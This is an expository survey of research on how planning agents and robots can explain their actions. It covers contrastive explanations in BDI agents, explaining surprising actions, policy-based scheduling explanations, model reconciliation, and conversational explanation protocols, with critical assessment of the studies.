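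In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis similarly distinguishes the reasons why we act from the reasons for which we act. Oversleeping explains why someone missed a lecture, but it isn't a consideration they acted on. It would be one if they went to a doctor because they kept oversleeping. Sandis asks whether robots can act on considerations in this sense, and thinks the answer matters if machines are going to make important decisions for us.

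Malle counts three kinds of mental state as reasons: beliefs, desires and valuings. A valuing is a liking or dislike for an action or its outcome, such as being fond of snow. Researchers who work on AI agents use "valuing" to mean a preference for one option over another.

Researchers disagree about whether an agent's preference is a reason for its action. Suppose a planning program picks one route over another because it costs less. Miller calls this a causal history, since minimising cost is a fixed trait of the program, whereas the computer scientist Michael Winikoff and colleagues treat preferences between options as reasons. The two views can be reconciled by separating the particular choice from the program's general tendency to minimise cost. The program compared the costs of the routes when it made the choice, so the lower cost works like a reason, while the general tendency is more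 like a personality trait.

People also explain a group's behavior differently depending on whether its members act together. Miller describes a study by Matthew O'Laughlin and Malle in which participants explained why people had come to a department store. Participants tended to give a causal history for unrelated shoppers, such as a sale that day, and a reason for a group of friends, such as wanting to spend the day together. If the same holds for machines, the right way to explain the behavior of a fleet of delivery robots may depend on whether the robots coordinate.

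### Do people expect the same from machines?

People readily apply this vocabulary to things without minds. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around. The viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. Maartje de Graaf and Malle argue that people will therefore expect machines to explain themselves the way people do.

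Thellman and de Graaf repeat the proposal in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* and list what it would require. A robot would have to distinguish its intentional actions from accidents, so that it gives reasons for taking a tray to the ward but a cause, such as a loose gripper, for dropping it. It would also have to refer to objects in ways that people recognise, although its sensors register the world differently from human eyes.

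Some evidence suggests that people like explanations of this kind. *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025) collected more than 1,300 explanations of driving in 14 scenarios. Participants rated explanations that cited a purpose significantly higher than counterfactual ones, and it made no difference whether a person or a computer was driving.

This doesn't show that the participants thought the car had a mind. *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* (Datteri, 2025) points out that somebody can take what Dennett calls the "intentional stance" towards a robot, and ascribe beliefs to it, without thinking the beliefs are real. Datteri adds that few studies of human-robot interaction have set out to ask people whether they think robots have minds.

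But people can also credit a robot with more mental ability than it has. Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video in which a person tried to trick a robot by moving a ball from under one cup to another while the robot was looking away. Of these participants, 19% attributed the robot's behaviour to a belief that the person was deceiving it, but such robots arguably can't form beliefs about other minds. Those who made this attribution were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation. A robot that talks about its beliefs might encourage this mistake, though the experiment didn't test that.

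### Programs with beliefs and goals

A BDI agent has beliefs, goals and a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger, a condition and a series of steps, which can be actions or further goals. When an event matches the trigger and the agent's beliefs satisfy the condition, the agent can adopt the plan as an intention. A "belief" here is an entry in the program's data, such as "Ann is in the office", so an explanation can cite it without assuming that the agent has a mind.

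A goal-plan tree shows how the agent's goals break down into smaller goals and finally into actions. Some goals require every branch below them, in sequence or in any order, while others require only one, which the agent chooses from those whose conditions hold. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can perform it, and postconditions, which the action makes true.

Early methods took fixed pieces from such a tree. In 2010 Joost Broekens, Maaike Harbers and colleagues compared three of them, which explained an action by the goal it served, the condition that made it possible, or the action that came next. Miller reports that people found the goal the most suitable explanation when a single action was enough to achieve it, but also valued hearing about the next action when the action was part of a longer sequence. In another method, Harbers combined the goal with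 the beliefs that enabled the action, as in "I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room".

Neither kind of answer explains why the agent chose one available option over another. *Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, therefore adds valuings and presents an algorithm that works on any goal-plan tree. Its example is an agent that wants coffee at a university and has three ways to get it.

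| Plan | Condition | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen coffee | A staff card is available | Get a card (its own or a colleague's), go to the kitchen, use the machine | Bad but free |
| Office coffee | Ann is in the office | Go to the office, get a pod, make the coffee | Good and free |
| Shop coffee | The agent has money | Go to the shop, pay, collect the coffee | Very good but expensive |

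### From the tree to an answer

Suppose the agent has money and its own card, and could borrow a colleague's card, but Ann is out. It gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee from the machine. Somebody asks, "Why did you get your own card?"

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, sets out how the algorithm finds the answer:

1. It checks that the agent performed the action. If not, the answer is "I didn't", which corrects the question as van Fraassen recommended.
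2. It collects desires, which are the goals above the action in the tree. It skips any goal that the agent could achieve in several ways, because the way it chose is more informative. "I wanted kitchen coffee" already implies "I wanted coffee".
3. It collects the beliefs that made the action possible. These are the preconditions of the action and of everything the agent did before it, along with the conditions on the branches that lead to it. It leaves out preconditions that an earlier step in the plan always brings about, such as being at the shop after going there.
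4. It collects the beliefs that ruled out alternatives. At each choice above the action, it records which options were impossible and why.
5. It collects valuings. At each of those choices, it records that the agent preferred the option it took to any other that was available.

Some trees specify that the agent tries options in a set order, or that only one option is possible at a time. The algorithm records no valuings for those choices because the agent never has two options to compare.

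The question about the card gets an answer with six factors. If the questioner adds "instead of a colleague's", the agent can leave out the factors that apply equally to both cards. The questioner evidently accepts that the agent was getting kitchen coffee, so the answer doesn't need to mention that goal, Ann's absence or the preference for the kitchen over the shop. The algorithm keeps only what bears on the last choice before the two actions diverge, and anything below that choice on the side the agent took. It also drops the preconditions of earlier actions, because Winikoff assumes that the action in the question is the first one that surprised the questioner.

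| Factor in the full answer | Foil: getting a colleague's card | Foil: going to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | Drop | Keep |
| It had its own card | Keep | Keep |
| A staff card was available | Drop | Keep |
| Ann wasn't in the office | Drop | Keep |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Keep | Keep |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Drop | Keep |

Winikoff works through the first foil, which leaves two factors. Applying the same definition to the second foil, going to the shop, removes no factors. But neither Ann's absence nor the agent's preference for its own card helps explain why it went to the kitchen rather than the shop, so Lipton's Difference Condition should exclude both. The algorithm keeps them because it filters factors by where a choice sits in the tree, without checking whether each one counts against the particular foil. It makes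 a finer check only when the options have a set order.

### When nobody states the foil

If the questioner doesn't state a foil, the algorithm considers every valid one. A valid foil is an action that the agent didn't perform but could have started instead. More precisely, the foil and the performed action must lie on different branches of some choice, and each must be a possible first action on its own branch. If the agent got its own card, the valid foils are getting a colleague's card, going to the office and going to the shop.

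The algorithm then keeps any factor that belongs in the answer for at least one of these foils. This rule is cautious because it never removes a factor the questioner might have needed. In the coffee example it removes nothing, since the answer for the shop foil includes all six factors. It removes more when the question concerns an action late in a long plan, because the preconditions of earlier actions don't belong in the answer for any of the foils.

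Some actions have no valid foil. For example, once the agent is in the kitchen with a card, the only action left in the tree is to use the machine. Someone who asks why the agent used it probably wants to know about an earlier choice.

### Explaining preferences and failures

The explanation "I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee" doesn't give the reason for the preference. In the earlier version of the algorithm, Winikoff and colleagues labelled each plan with its quality, cost and distance, and ranked how much each of these mattered to the agent. The program could then give this explanation: the agent chose kitchen coffee, despite its lower quality, because it was cheaper and closer.

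That version also handled failed plans. Suppose the agent goes to the office for coffee, but Ann has left for a meeting by the time it arrives, so it goes to the shop instead. When asked why, it says that it had money, that it prefers good coffee and that it tried and failed to get coffee from the office. The answer needs to include the failed attempt because that led the agent to go to the shop.

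Another type of factor, which the paper calls a link, explains an action by what it makes possible later, as in "I went to the kitchen in order to get coffee".

Winikoff and colleagues tested these ingredients in two surveys. In the first, 109 people ranked five explanations of the agent's behaviour. They preferred the one that combined valuings with beliefs and the one that gave a specific valuing, such as "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop", to the other three, which included Harbers's combination of a goal and enabling beliefs. In the second survey, about a software assistant, people preferred explanations that contained beliefs, desires and valuings, but didn't favour those with links. Of the four ingredients, valuings were most strongly associated with a high ranking.

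Rankings measure what people like, and both surveys asked about explanations of behaviour that the researchers had already described. The results don't show whether knowing the agent's preferences would help anyone predict its next choice.

### Are shorter answers better?

To measure how much a foil shortens an answer, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each and explained every action that had a valid foil. Once the full answers had more than ten factors, the median length of the contrastive answers stayed roughly constant as the full answers grew. Contrastive answers were also much shorter on two existing trees, for an elevator controller and a logistics program. A foil can only remove factors, so these tests show how much shorter the answers become, but not whether the right factors remain.

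Winikoff then ran an online study with 161 respondents. The analysis excluded 57 who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust, leaving 104. Each participant read about three situations involving a pancake-making robot and three involving a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones and a third none. At the end, everyone compared full and contrastive explanations side by side.

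| Measure | Contrastive compared with full |
|---|---|
| Trust in the system | Higher for both systems |
| Belief that the system acted correctly | Higher in two of six scenarios |
| People's rating of their own understanding | Higher in one of six scenarios |
| Quality and level of detail | No significant difference |
| Preference when shown both | Contrastive in two scenarios, full in two, no significant preference in two |

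Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who received full explanations were less likely to believe that the system had acted correctly than people who received none. In the discussion, Winikoff says that full explanations reduced trust compared with none, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Some of the positive results are also fragile, because Winikoff tested many combinations of scenario and measure, and several differences only just reached significance.

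The wording of the scenarios may partly explain the pattern. In one, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The full answer mentions that the first side is ready, while the contrastive one is "I did this because I have a spatula". That explains why the robot didn't toss the pancake, but not why it flipped it at that moment. People preferred the full answer, and Winikoff suggests that the foil didn't match what they had in mind.

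The drone scenario, which had the same result, has a similar problem. The drone has agreed to guide a rescuer, but its battery is low and it flies towards a charging station. The contrastive answer explains that it didn't start charging straight away because it hadn't reached the station. Most people would probably want to know why it had abandoned the rescuer, and only the full answer mentions the low battery. For these reasons, Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil.

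Trust is also a doubtful measure of success. Both systems behaved sensibly in every scenario, so trusting them more was reasonable. The study didn't include a faulty system, so it can't show whether contrastive answers help people notice mistakes or make any system look more competent. If a drone had flown to the station because of a broken battery gauge, a good explanation should have lowered people's trust in it.

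Winikoff cites a more informative test of explanations from autonomous vehicles, by Daniel Omeiza and colleagues. Contrastive explanations didn't significantly improve people's understanding over ordinary "why" explanations, but they did help people assign accountability for a collision or near miss. A regulator investigating an accident would care more about accountability than about people's reported trust in the car.

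### Explaining only what surprises people

A robot that explained every action would soon annoy the people around it. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked 33 people from several universities about a kitchen robot that did unexpected things. In one example, a user asks the robot to put the cups from a table into the dishwasher, and the robot goes to the dishwasher first even though it is closer to the table.

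Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3. For someone with a 50% chance of wanting an explanation, one more point would raise the chance to about 77%. Participants also rated how useful they found six kinds of explanation.

| What the explanation contained | Mean usefulness, from 1 to 5 |
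|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| Its high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The action itself | 1.53 |

The kitchen users had given the robot its goal, so hearing it again told them nothing. This may explain why goals scored low there, even though people like explanations of driving that cite a purpose. Miller describes work by Yoshihisa Kashima and colleagues, which found that when people explain one another's actions, they leave out beliefs that are already clear to the listener. The same would apply to goals here. A pedestrian watching a car brake may not know what the braking is for, so stating its purpose is more useful.

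Wang and colleagues turned their results into two algorithms for BDI robots. For each action, the first algorithm lists the actions that the user expects to follow it. If the robot's next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it and adds it, so it won't explain the same sequence again. Designers can add obvious pairs beforehand, such as opening a door and going through it, and can keep separate lists for each user.

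The second algorithm selects what to include in the explanation. It gathers the conditions that led the robot to adopt its current plan and the larger plans it belongs to. It then finds the next action that will change one of those conditions, and reports the conditions and the actions up to that point. In the kitchen, the robot would explain that the dishwasher is closed and that it is going there to open it.

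This model of surprise is simple because it considers only pairs of actions and ignores the circumstances. Suppose the robot has explained once why it went to the dishwasher before collecting the cups. If it uses the same order again when the dishwasher is already open, the user may be just as puzzled, but the robot won't explain it. Wang and colleagues built a working prototype for a simulated household but haven't tested its explanations on users.

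### Explaining by the rules an alternative would break

A scheduling program can explain a choice by showing what would go wrong otherwise, even if it has no tree of plans. Merhout and Inclezan (2026) did this in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* for a program that assigns hospital nurses to shifts. The program has 20 policies, most of which record nurses' preferences. It may break a policy, but incurs a penalty, and it looks for the schedule with the smallest penalties.

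The penalties represent priorities. Breaking a nurse's preference adds 3 points. Understaffing a shift adds 5 points plus 1 for each missing nurse, so a night shift with one nurse instead of three adds 7.

To ask about a schedule, a user fills in a template, such as "Why was Zelda scheduled for the Weekly Day Off shift on February 3, 2024?" The program then forbids that assignment, searches for the best remaining schedule and lists the policies that schedule breaks. One policy is Zelda's preference for having Saturdays off, and February 3 was a Saturday. Every schedule that made Zelda work or gave Zelda a different day off would have broken this policy, so the program gives it as the reason.

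This method constructs the foil and reports its drawbacks, whereas Winikoff's algorithm examines the choices the agent made. The method works well for Zelda because the policy it cites helped determine the original schedule. It works less well for Howard, a nurse without recorded preferences, who worked the evening shift on 8 February. When a user asks why Howard didn't get the day shift, the program has to search a huge number of schedules and stops at a time limit, which Merhout and Inclezan set at five seconds. The best schedule it has found by then puts Yanni, who prefers days, on the night shift.

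The program then reports that if Howard had worked the day shift, "all possible schedules would violate policies". The search didn't establish that. The output includes a note that other schedules may break different policies, but leaves out the possibility that one might break none. If such a schedule exists, Howard got the evening shift by chance, not because of Yanni's preference. An accurate report would have stated only that the program found no schedule without a violation in the time available.

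Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. Nine said that each explanation made sense on first reading. Three wanted more information about Zelda's schedule, and five wanted more about Howard's. But the survey had no comparison group, and the answers don't show that the explanations were true, because a false explanation can also make sense.

### Where the reasons come from

BDI explanations have an advantage over surrogates because they cite the beliefs and goals that the program uses to decide what to do. If the delivery robot wrongly believed that the short corridor was blocked, an explanation that cites this belief is still faithful. It is also especially useful, because the hospital can learn from it that the robot's information needs correcting.

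Explanations that cite valuings are less reliable. In the 2026 version, the algorithm infers a preference from the agent taking one available option instead of another. If the agent picks at random among available plans, the algorithm will still report that the agent preferred its own card to a colleague's. The earlier version avoids this problem if the agent uses the labels for quality, cost and distance when it chooses.

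The explanations also depend on the names that programmers give to goals and conditions. A programmer could call a plan "take the safe route" without including any step that checks for danger. The robot would then tell the nurse that it wanted to take the safe route, and the algorithm could not detect the problem.

Many robots combine a BDI program with learned components. A neural network might examine camera images and add "the short corridor is blocked" to the robot's beliefs. The BDI explanation would faithfully describe how the robot chose its route, but it would not explain why the robot held that belief. If the nurse can see that the corridor is clear and asks why the robot believed otherwise, answering requires a method for explaining the network's predictions.

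Researchers can ascribe beliefs and intentions to an agent by observing what it does, even if it has learned its whole behaviour and stores no beliefs or plans to cite. Winikoff points to work by Victor Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, who summarise an opaque agent's behaviour as a graph and use the graph to answer questions about what the agent intends. In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese (2026) considers an autonomous car that brakes hard and stops when another vehicle starts to merge in front of it. The car could have slowed down gently, or kept its speed and expected the other driver to yield.

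"The car intended to avoid a collision" fits both braking and slowing down gently, so it doesn't explain why the car braked instead of slowing down gently. The car may instead have learned to brake whenever something large appears on its left, whether or not a collision is likely. Heider's work suggests one way to test for a goal. An agent with a goal will try other means when something blocks the first, as Romeo would climb a wall to reach Juliet, whereas iron filings drawn to a magnet stop at an obstacle. Researchers could put the car in simulated situations where braking would cause a collision and swerving would prevent one. If it still brakes, it probably wasn't braking to avoid collisions.

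## Fitting an explanation to what the listener believes

A robot's beliefs and goals explain its actions only to someone who already knows roughly what the robot can do. Suppose the delivery robot tells a nurse that it took the long corridor because the short one has fire doors. A nurse who thinks the robot can push fire doors open will still be puzzled. To help, the robot has to find out that the nurse believes this and explain that it can't open them.

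Researchers have tried to fit explanations to the listener's beliefs in two ways. Some work on planning programs and have a robot calculate which of the listener's beliefs to correct. Others study how people clear up misunderstandings in conversation and write rules that let a program take part in such a conversation.

### Correcting the listener's model

A planning program searches for a series of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Such programs used to explain their plans using only their own model of the task. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) called this a "soliloquy". Such an explanation may suit an engineer who knows the program well, but most listeners have a different model of the task.

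A model M, in their definition, consists of:

- a set of facts that can be true or false, such as "the arm is tucked";
- a set of actions, each with a cost, preconditions that must hold beforehand, and effects that make facts true or false;
- a starting situation and a goal.

The cost of a plan π in M, written C(π, M), is the total cost of its actions, or infinity if the plan would fail in M. C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal in M, and any plan with that cost is optimal in M.

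M^R is the robot's own model, and M^H is what the human believes that model to be. M^H is about the robot, not the human's own abilities. The nurse knows that nurses can open fire doors but is wrong about whether the robot can.

A plan π* needs explaining if it is optimal in M^R but not in M^H, because the human can then think of a cheaper plan or doesn't expect the robot's plan to work. An explanation is a set of corrections to M^H, each of them true in M^R. It is complete if, in the corrected model M̂,

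C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂)

After the explanation, the listener can no longer think of a better plan than the robot's. The foil is every other plan the listener might have had in mind. Chakraborti and colleagues call this process "model reconciliation". It can correct the listener's beliefs about both the situation and how the robot works, whereas Dominik and Drechsler's scheme keeps the listener's model of the system fixed.

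### The Fetch robot

Fetch is a wheeled robot with an arm. It may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and crouches before it moves, and tucking the arm also makes it crouch. To carry a block, it picks up the block, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down. A user who doesn't know about the risk of toppling expects the same plan without the tuck. If plans are judged only by their number of actions, the tuck looks unnecessary to that user.

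The user's model lacks three facts:

- A: moving requires a tucked arm.
- B: moving requires a crouch.
- C: tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch.

The robot could mention any combination of them.

| Facts the user learns | Best plan in the user's corrected model | Is the robot's plan optimal in that model? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pick up, move, put down | No, the tuck seems unnecessary |
| A | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Yes |
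| B | Pick up, crouch, move, put down | No, it seems bound to fail |
| C | Pick up, move, put down | No, the tuck seems unnecessary |
| A and B | Pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | No, it seems bound to fail |
| A and C | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Yes |
| B and C | Pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down | Yes, as one of two equally good plans |
| A, B and C | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Yes |

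Fact A is enough by itself, so the shortest complete explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. But if the user later reads in the manual that moving also requires a crouch, the robot's plan will look wrong again, because the user thinks crouching is a separate step.

An explanation is monotonic if no further true correction can undo it. Chakraborti and colleagues give B and C as the shortest monotonic explanation here. By their definition, A and C would do equally well, and I think most users would prefer that pair. Someone who knows only B and C can see that crouching alone would have worked, and may still ask why the robot tucked its arm, which A would explain. An explanation can pass the test for completeness even when another plan ties with the robot's, so a complete explanation may show that no plan is better without showing why the robot chose this one over an equally good one.

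### Four kinds of explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues compare several kinds of explanation on four properties. An explanation should be complete, concise, monotonic and easy for the robot to compute.

| Kind | What it contains | Complete | Concise | Monotonic | Easy to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | Every difference that concerns an action in the plan | Not always | Sometimes | No | Yes |
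| Model patch | Every difference between the two models | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minimally complete | The fewest corrections that make the plan optimal | Yes | Yes | No | Often not |
| Minimally monotonic | The fewest corrections that make the plan optimal and keep it so | Yes | Fairly | Yes | Often not |

A plan patch can leave out the fact that the listener needs. The robot's route along the long corridor doesn't include opening a fire door, so a plan patch wouldn't mention that the robot can't open one, and the nurse would still think the short corridor was better. A plan patch can also be longer than necessary. For Fetch, all three missing facts concern tucking or moving, so the plan patch contains everything in the model patch.

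Finding a minimally complete explanation requires a search through possible models:

1. The program starts with M^H and checks whether the robot's plan is optimal in it.
2. If not, it makes one correction at a time, always choosing changes that bring the model closer to M^R. It first tries those that concern actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the human currently expects.
3. It goes through smaller sets of corrections before larger ones, and stops at the first model in which the robot's plan is optimal.

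To find a minimally monotonic explanation, the program works backwards from M^R, looking for the largest set of differences it can safely leave unmentioned. A set is safe to leave out if the plan stays optimal whichever of its differences the human later discovers. The explanation consists of the remaining differences. If a set is not safe to leave out, neither is any larger set that contains it, so the program can skip those. Ten differences give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible models, but with this shortcut the program examined only 32 to 128 of them in four test problems.

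The search is still slow, because each check of whether a plan is optimal requires solving a planning problem. Chakraborti and colleagues tested it on three standard planning tasks, creating the human's model by deleting random parts of the robot's. In a block-stacking task with ten differences, minimally complete explanations contained two or three corrections and took 12 seconds to about two minutes to find. Minimally monotonic ones contained three to five and took 5 to 18 minutes. In a task about planetary rovers, one or two corrections were enough, while plan patches included at least nine of the ten differences. But in a logistics task with five differences, a complete explanation needed four or all five, so searching for a short one gained little.

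The time also grows quickly with the number of differences. For one block-stacking problem, it rose from 18 seconds with three differences to almost two hours with ten.

A faster version replaces the check for optimality with simpler checks, such as whether each action achieves something the plan needs later. In two logistics problems, it stopped after three corrections although a complete explanation needed five, so the user could still have had a better plan in mind.

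### What people did with these explanations

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up paper with the same main title, tested the idea on people in a mock search-and-rescue mission. A robot inside a damaged building has information about which passages rubble has blocked, while its commander outside has only the old map.

In the first study, participants played the robot. They saw both maps and 12 routes, and marked corrections on the commander's map to show that each route would work and was the best available. The researchers excluded five people who had misread the instructions, which left 22. Twelve received only that task, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten were also asked to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations.

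The study shows that people can find minimal explanations when they want to. They gave short explanations when the researchers told them to, and long ones otherwise. The maps had few differences and there was no time limit, so marking everything was easy. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) therefore overstate these results in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book on this line of research, when they say that people often "naturally calculate" such explanations.

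Participants were also less sure that map corrections were sufficient than that they were necessary, and many added written comments. Some compared the cost of the route with that of a particular alternative. Others left out corrections that the commander could work out by watching. If the robot drives through a passage that the old map shows as blocked, the commander can see that the passage is clear.

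In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether a robot's route on each of 12 maps was the best route or merely one that worked. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. There was no penalty for passing. Participants received $10 plus a bonus of up to $10 based on their score. For six of the maps, the robot always used its best route and offered a plan patch, a model patch or a minimally complete explanation, chosen at random.

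Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because after a model patch or a minimally complete explanation of the robot's best route, the right answer was always "optimal", so a participant who just trusted the robot would have been right every time. The study also had no comparison group that had to judge the routes without explanations. The plan patch results are more informative. On four or five maps (the paper gives both numbers), the plan patch could establish only that the route would work, and participants mostly drew that conclusion and no more.

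Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. As in Winikoff's study of the pancake robot and the drone, the robot never proposed a plan that would fail, so nobody could tell whether the explanations would have exposed one.

A robot can also avoid the need to explain by doing what people expect. Chakraborti and colleagues compared three kinds of route. The robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to explain. Compromise routes had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. Routes that were optimal on the commander's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. People still asked for an explanation of these routes about a third of the time. They weren't perfect planners, and may not have noticed that the route was the best one on their own map.

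The theory assumes that the listener can find the optimal plan as well as the robot can. If the listener can't, correcting every false belief may not be enough, and the robot may have to compare its plan with the alternative the listener has in mind.

How much the listener is told at once also matters. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) divides explanations into parts and gives each part shortly before the step it concerns. In its example, a voice assistant mentions that there are no coffee beans when it suggests instant coffee, and mentions that the car is broken only when it is time to call a taxi. People who worked with a simulated rover found explanations in parts less mentally demanding and preferred them. But a later correction can make an earlier step look wrong. One of the paper's three methods searches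 for parts that avoid this. Another explains only the next action, on the assumption that busy people won't look back.

### When the robot doesn't know what the listener believes

Model reconciliation requires M^H, and Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the robot had it. A robot in a hospital usually wouldn't have it. Sreedharan and colleagues describe several ways to reconcile models without it.

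The robot can list the points it is unsure about in the human's model. Four uncertain points give 2⁴, or 16, possible versions of that model, and a conformant explanation makes the robot's plan optimal in all of them. The robot only has to check two versions, the most permissive, where every uncertain point is set to make the task easier, and the most restrictive, where every point is set to make it harder. If the plan works in the restrictive version, it works in all 16. If no other plan is better in the permissive version, none is better in the rest, because any plan that works in another version also works in the permissive one.

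Conformant explanations tend to tell people things they already know, so the robot could ask questions first, such as whether the commander knows that a passage has collapsed. If they do, the plan may already make sense and the robot can stop. Sreedharan and colleagues call this a conditional explanation, and point out that one could see it as "lying by omission", because the robot uses gaps in the commander's knowledge to explain less.

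A third method uses people's judgments of plans instead of a model of the listener's beliefs. Researchers show people the steps of various plans along with various facts about the robot, and record which steps make sense to them. A program learns from these answers to predict which facts will make a new plan acceptable. This works only if later users resemble the people who gave the answers.

The robot can also assume that the listener's model is a simplified version of its own, with some facts missing. The listener proposes an alternative, and the robot reveals only the missing facts needed to show that the alternative would fail. If the nurse suggests the short corridor, the robot mentions the fire doors. The method still works if the nurse knew more than the robot assumed, though the explanation may repeat something the nurse already knows. If the nurse has false beliefs that make the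 robot's plan look impossible, the method needs extra steps.

When there are several short explanations to choose from, counting the corrections in each is a rough measure of which one suits the listener. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which people valued some corrections more than others even though the theory treated them as equivalent.

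Researchers have also applied reconciliation to tasks that have no solution. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) does this for systems that combine discrete choices with continuous quantities, such as the water level in a tank. The explanation is a set of requirements that can't all hold at once but could if any one were dropped. Someone who wrongly expected the task to be possible can then see which requirements conflict.

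### Grice and Hilton on conversation

Asking the listener what they believe turns an explanation into a conversation, and conversations have rules. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people who talk to each other assume that both are cooperating, and described what this involves in four maxims:

- Quality: say only what you believe to be true and have enough evidence for.
- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
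- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

The psychologist Denis Hilton applied these to explanation. In his conversational model, the explainer works out what caused the event and then presents whichever causes will clear up what puzzles a particular listener.

Miller describes an experiment by Ben Slugoski and colleagues that supports this. Participants read a report about George, a boy charged with assault after a fight at school. The report described both his character and the circumstances of the fight. Participants then explained the assault to someone they believed knew about only one of these, and they tended to cite the one the listener didn't know about.

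Model reconciliation fits most of this. A minimal explanation follows the maxim of quantity, which a robot would break by telling the Fetch user all three missing facts. But the method follows only half of the maxim of quality, because the robot says what it believes without checking whether it has enough evidence. If its map is out of date and the nurse's is right, reconciliation will replace the nurse's true belief with a false one. Letting the nurse challenge the explanation might prevent this.

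### A protocol drawn from real dialogues

In *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2018) wanted to base rules for explanatory conversations on what people do, since earlier models were mostly theoretical. They collected 398 dialogues, labelled each part by its function, such as a "why" question or a counter-argument, and looked for common sequences. The largest group, 145 dialogues, came from US Supreme Court hearings. Others came from journalists' interviews, question sessions on Reddit and conversations with chatbots.

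The resulting protocol works as follows:

1. A conversation can begin with a question, an explanation that nobody asked for, or an argument.
2. Before answering a question, the explainer may ask for clarification. The robot might ask the nurse which trip they mean.
3. The explainer gives an explanation.
4. The explainee can acknowledge it, ask a follow-up question on the same topic, or challenge it.
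5. A follow-up question leads to a further explanation, and this can happen any number of times.
6. A challenge starts an argument within the explanation. The other party can accept the point, counter it or explain further. Afterwards the conversation returns to the explanation or ends.
7. A question on a new topic starts a new dialogue.

The request-and-response sketch by Ciatto and colleagues also lets the explainee ask again, but it does not cover a nurse who understands the robot's answer and thinks it is wrong. In the 398 dialogues, people often argued with one another but hardly ever with chatbots.

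An older model by the philosopher Douglas Walton includes a stage in which the explainer checks whether the explainee has understood. Madumal and colleagues found no such stage in their data, and treat an acknowledgement as the sign of success. Their protocol probably describes ordinary conversation better, but Walton's model seems a better guide for designers. People can say "OK" for reasons other than understanding, such as wanting the conversation to end. A hospital that relies on nurses to take over from a robot would want to check that they know what the robot can't do.

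In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Madumal, Miller and colleagues then tested the protocol with 14 people playing *Ticket to Ride*, a game about building railway routes. An assistant used the opponent's eye movements to predict which routes they would build, and discussed its predictions with the player by text. A program made the predictions, but, unknown to the players, a person worded the assistant's messages.

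In one exchange, the assistant said the opponent would extend a route to Kansas City. The player asked whether the opponent was going to Pittsburgh, and the assistant explained further. The player then objected that the opponent was heading for El Paso, and the assistant agreed, because the opponent was now looking there.

Of the 101 dialogues, 96 followed the protocol. The other five broke it because a player did two things at once, such as raising an objection before the assistant had answered a question.

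A fit of 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because the hidden person was following the protocol, so half of each conversation was bound to fit. The protocol also allows most of what people would want to say. The test shows that people can talk to a program under these rules without much trouble, but not that they understood the predictions better than they would have from a single message.

### Explaining with language models

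In 2021 NIST knew of no AI system that could explain itself in a two-way conversation. Researchers had worked on the problem for decades. In 1993, Alison Cawsey's EDGE system was already using interaction to update what it stored about a user. But programs were bad at understanding freely worded questions, which is why Madumal and colleagues needed a hidden person. Large language models can now handle such questions.

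*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a system in which one language model translates the user's question into a formal query, a separate program computes the explanation from the planning problem, and a language model puts the result into ordinary words. The user can then question the answer. For example, if the answer is that the robot can't take the short corridor because it must arrive by noon, the nurse may ask why it must arrive by noon. The paper's user study compares this interface with one built from fixed templates. It measures how well people do at a planning task and what they think of the system, neither of which Madumal and colleagues measured.

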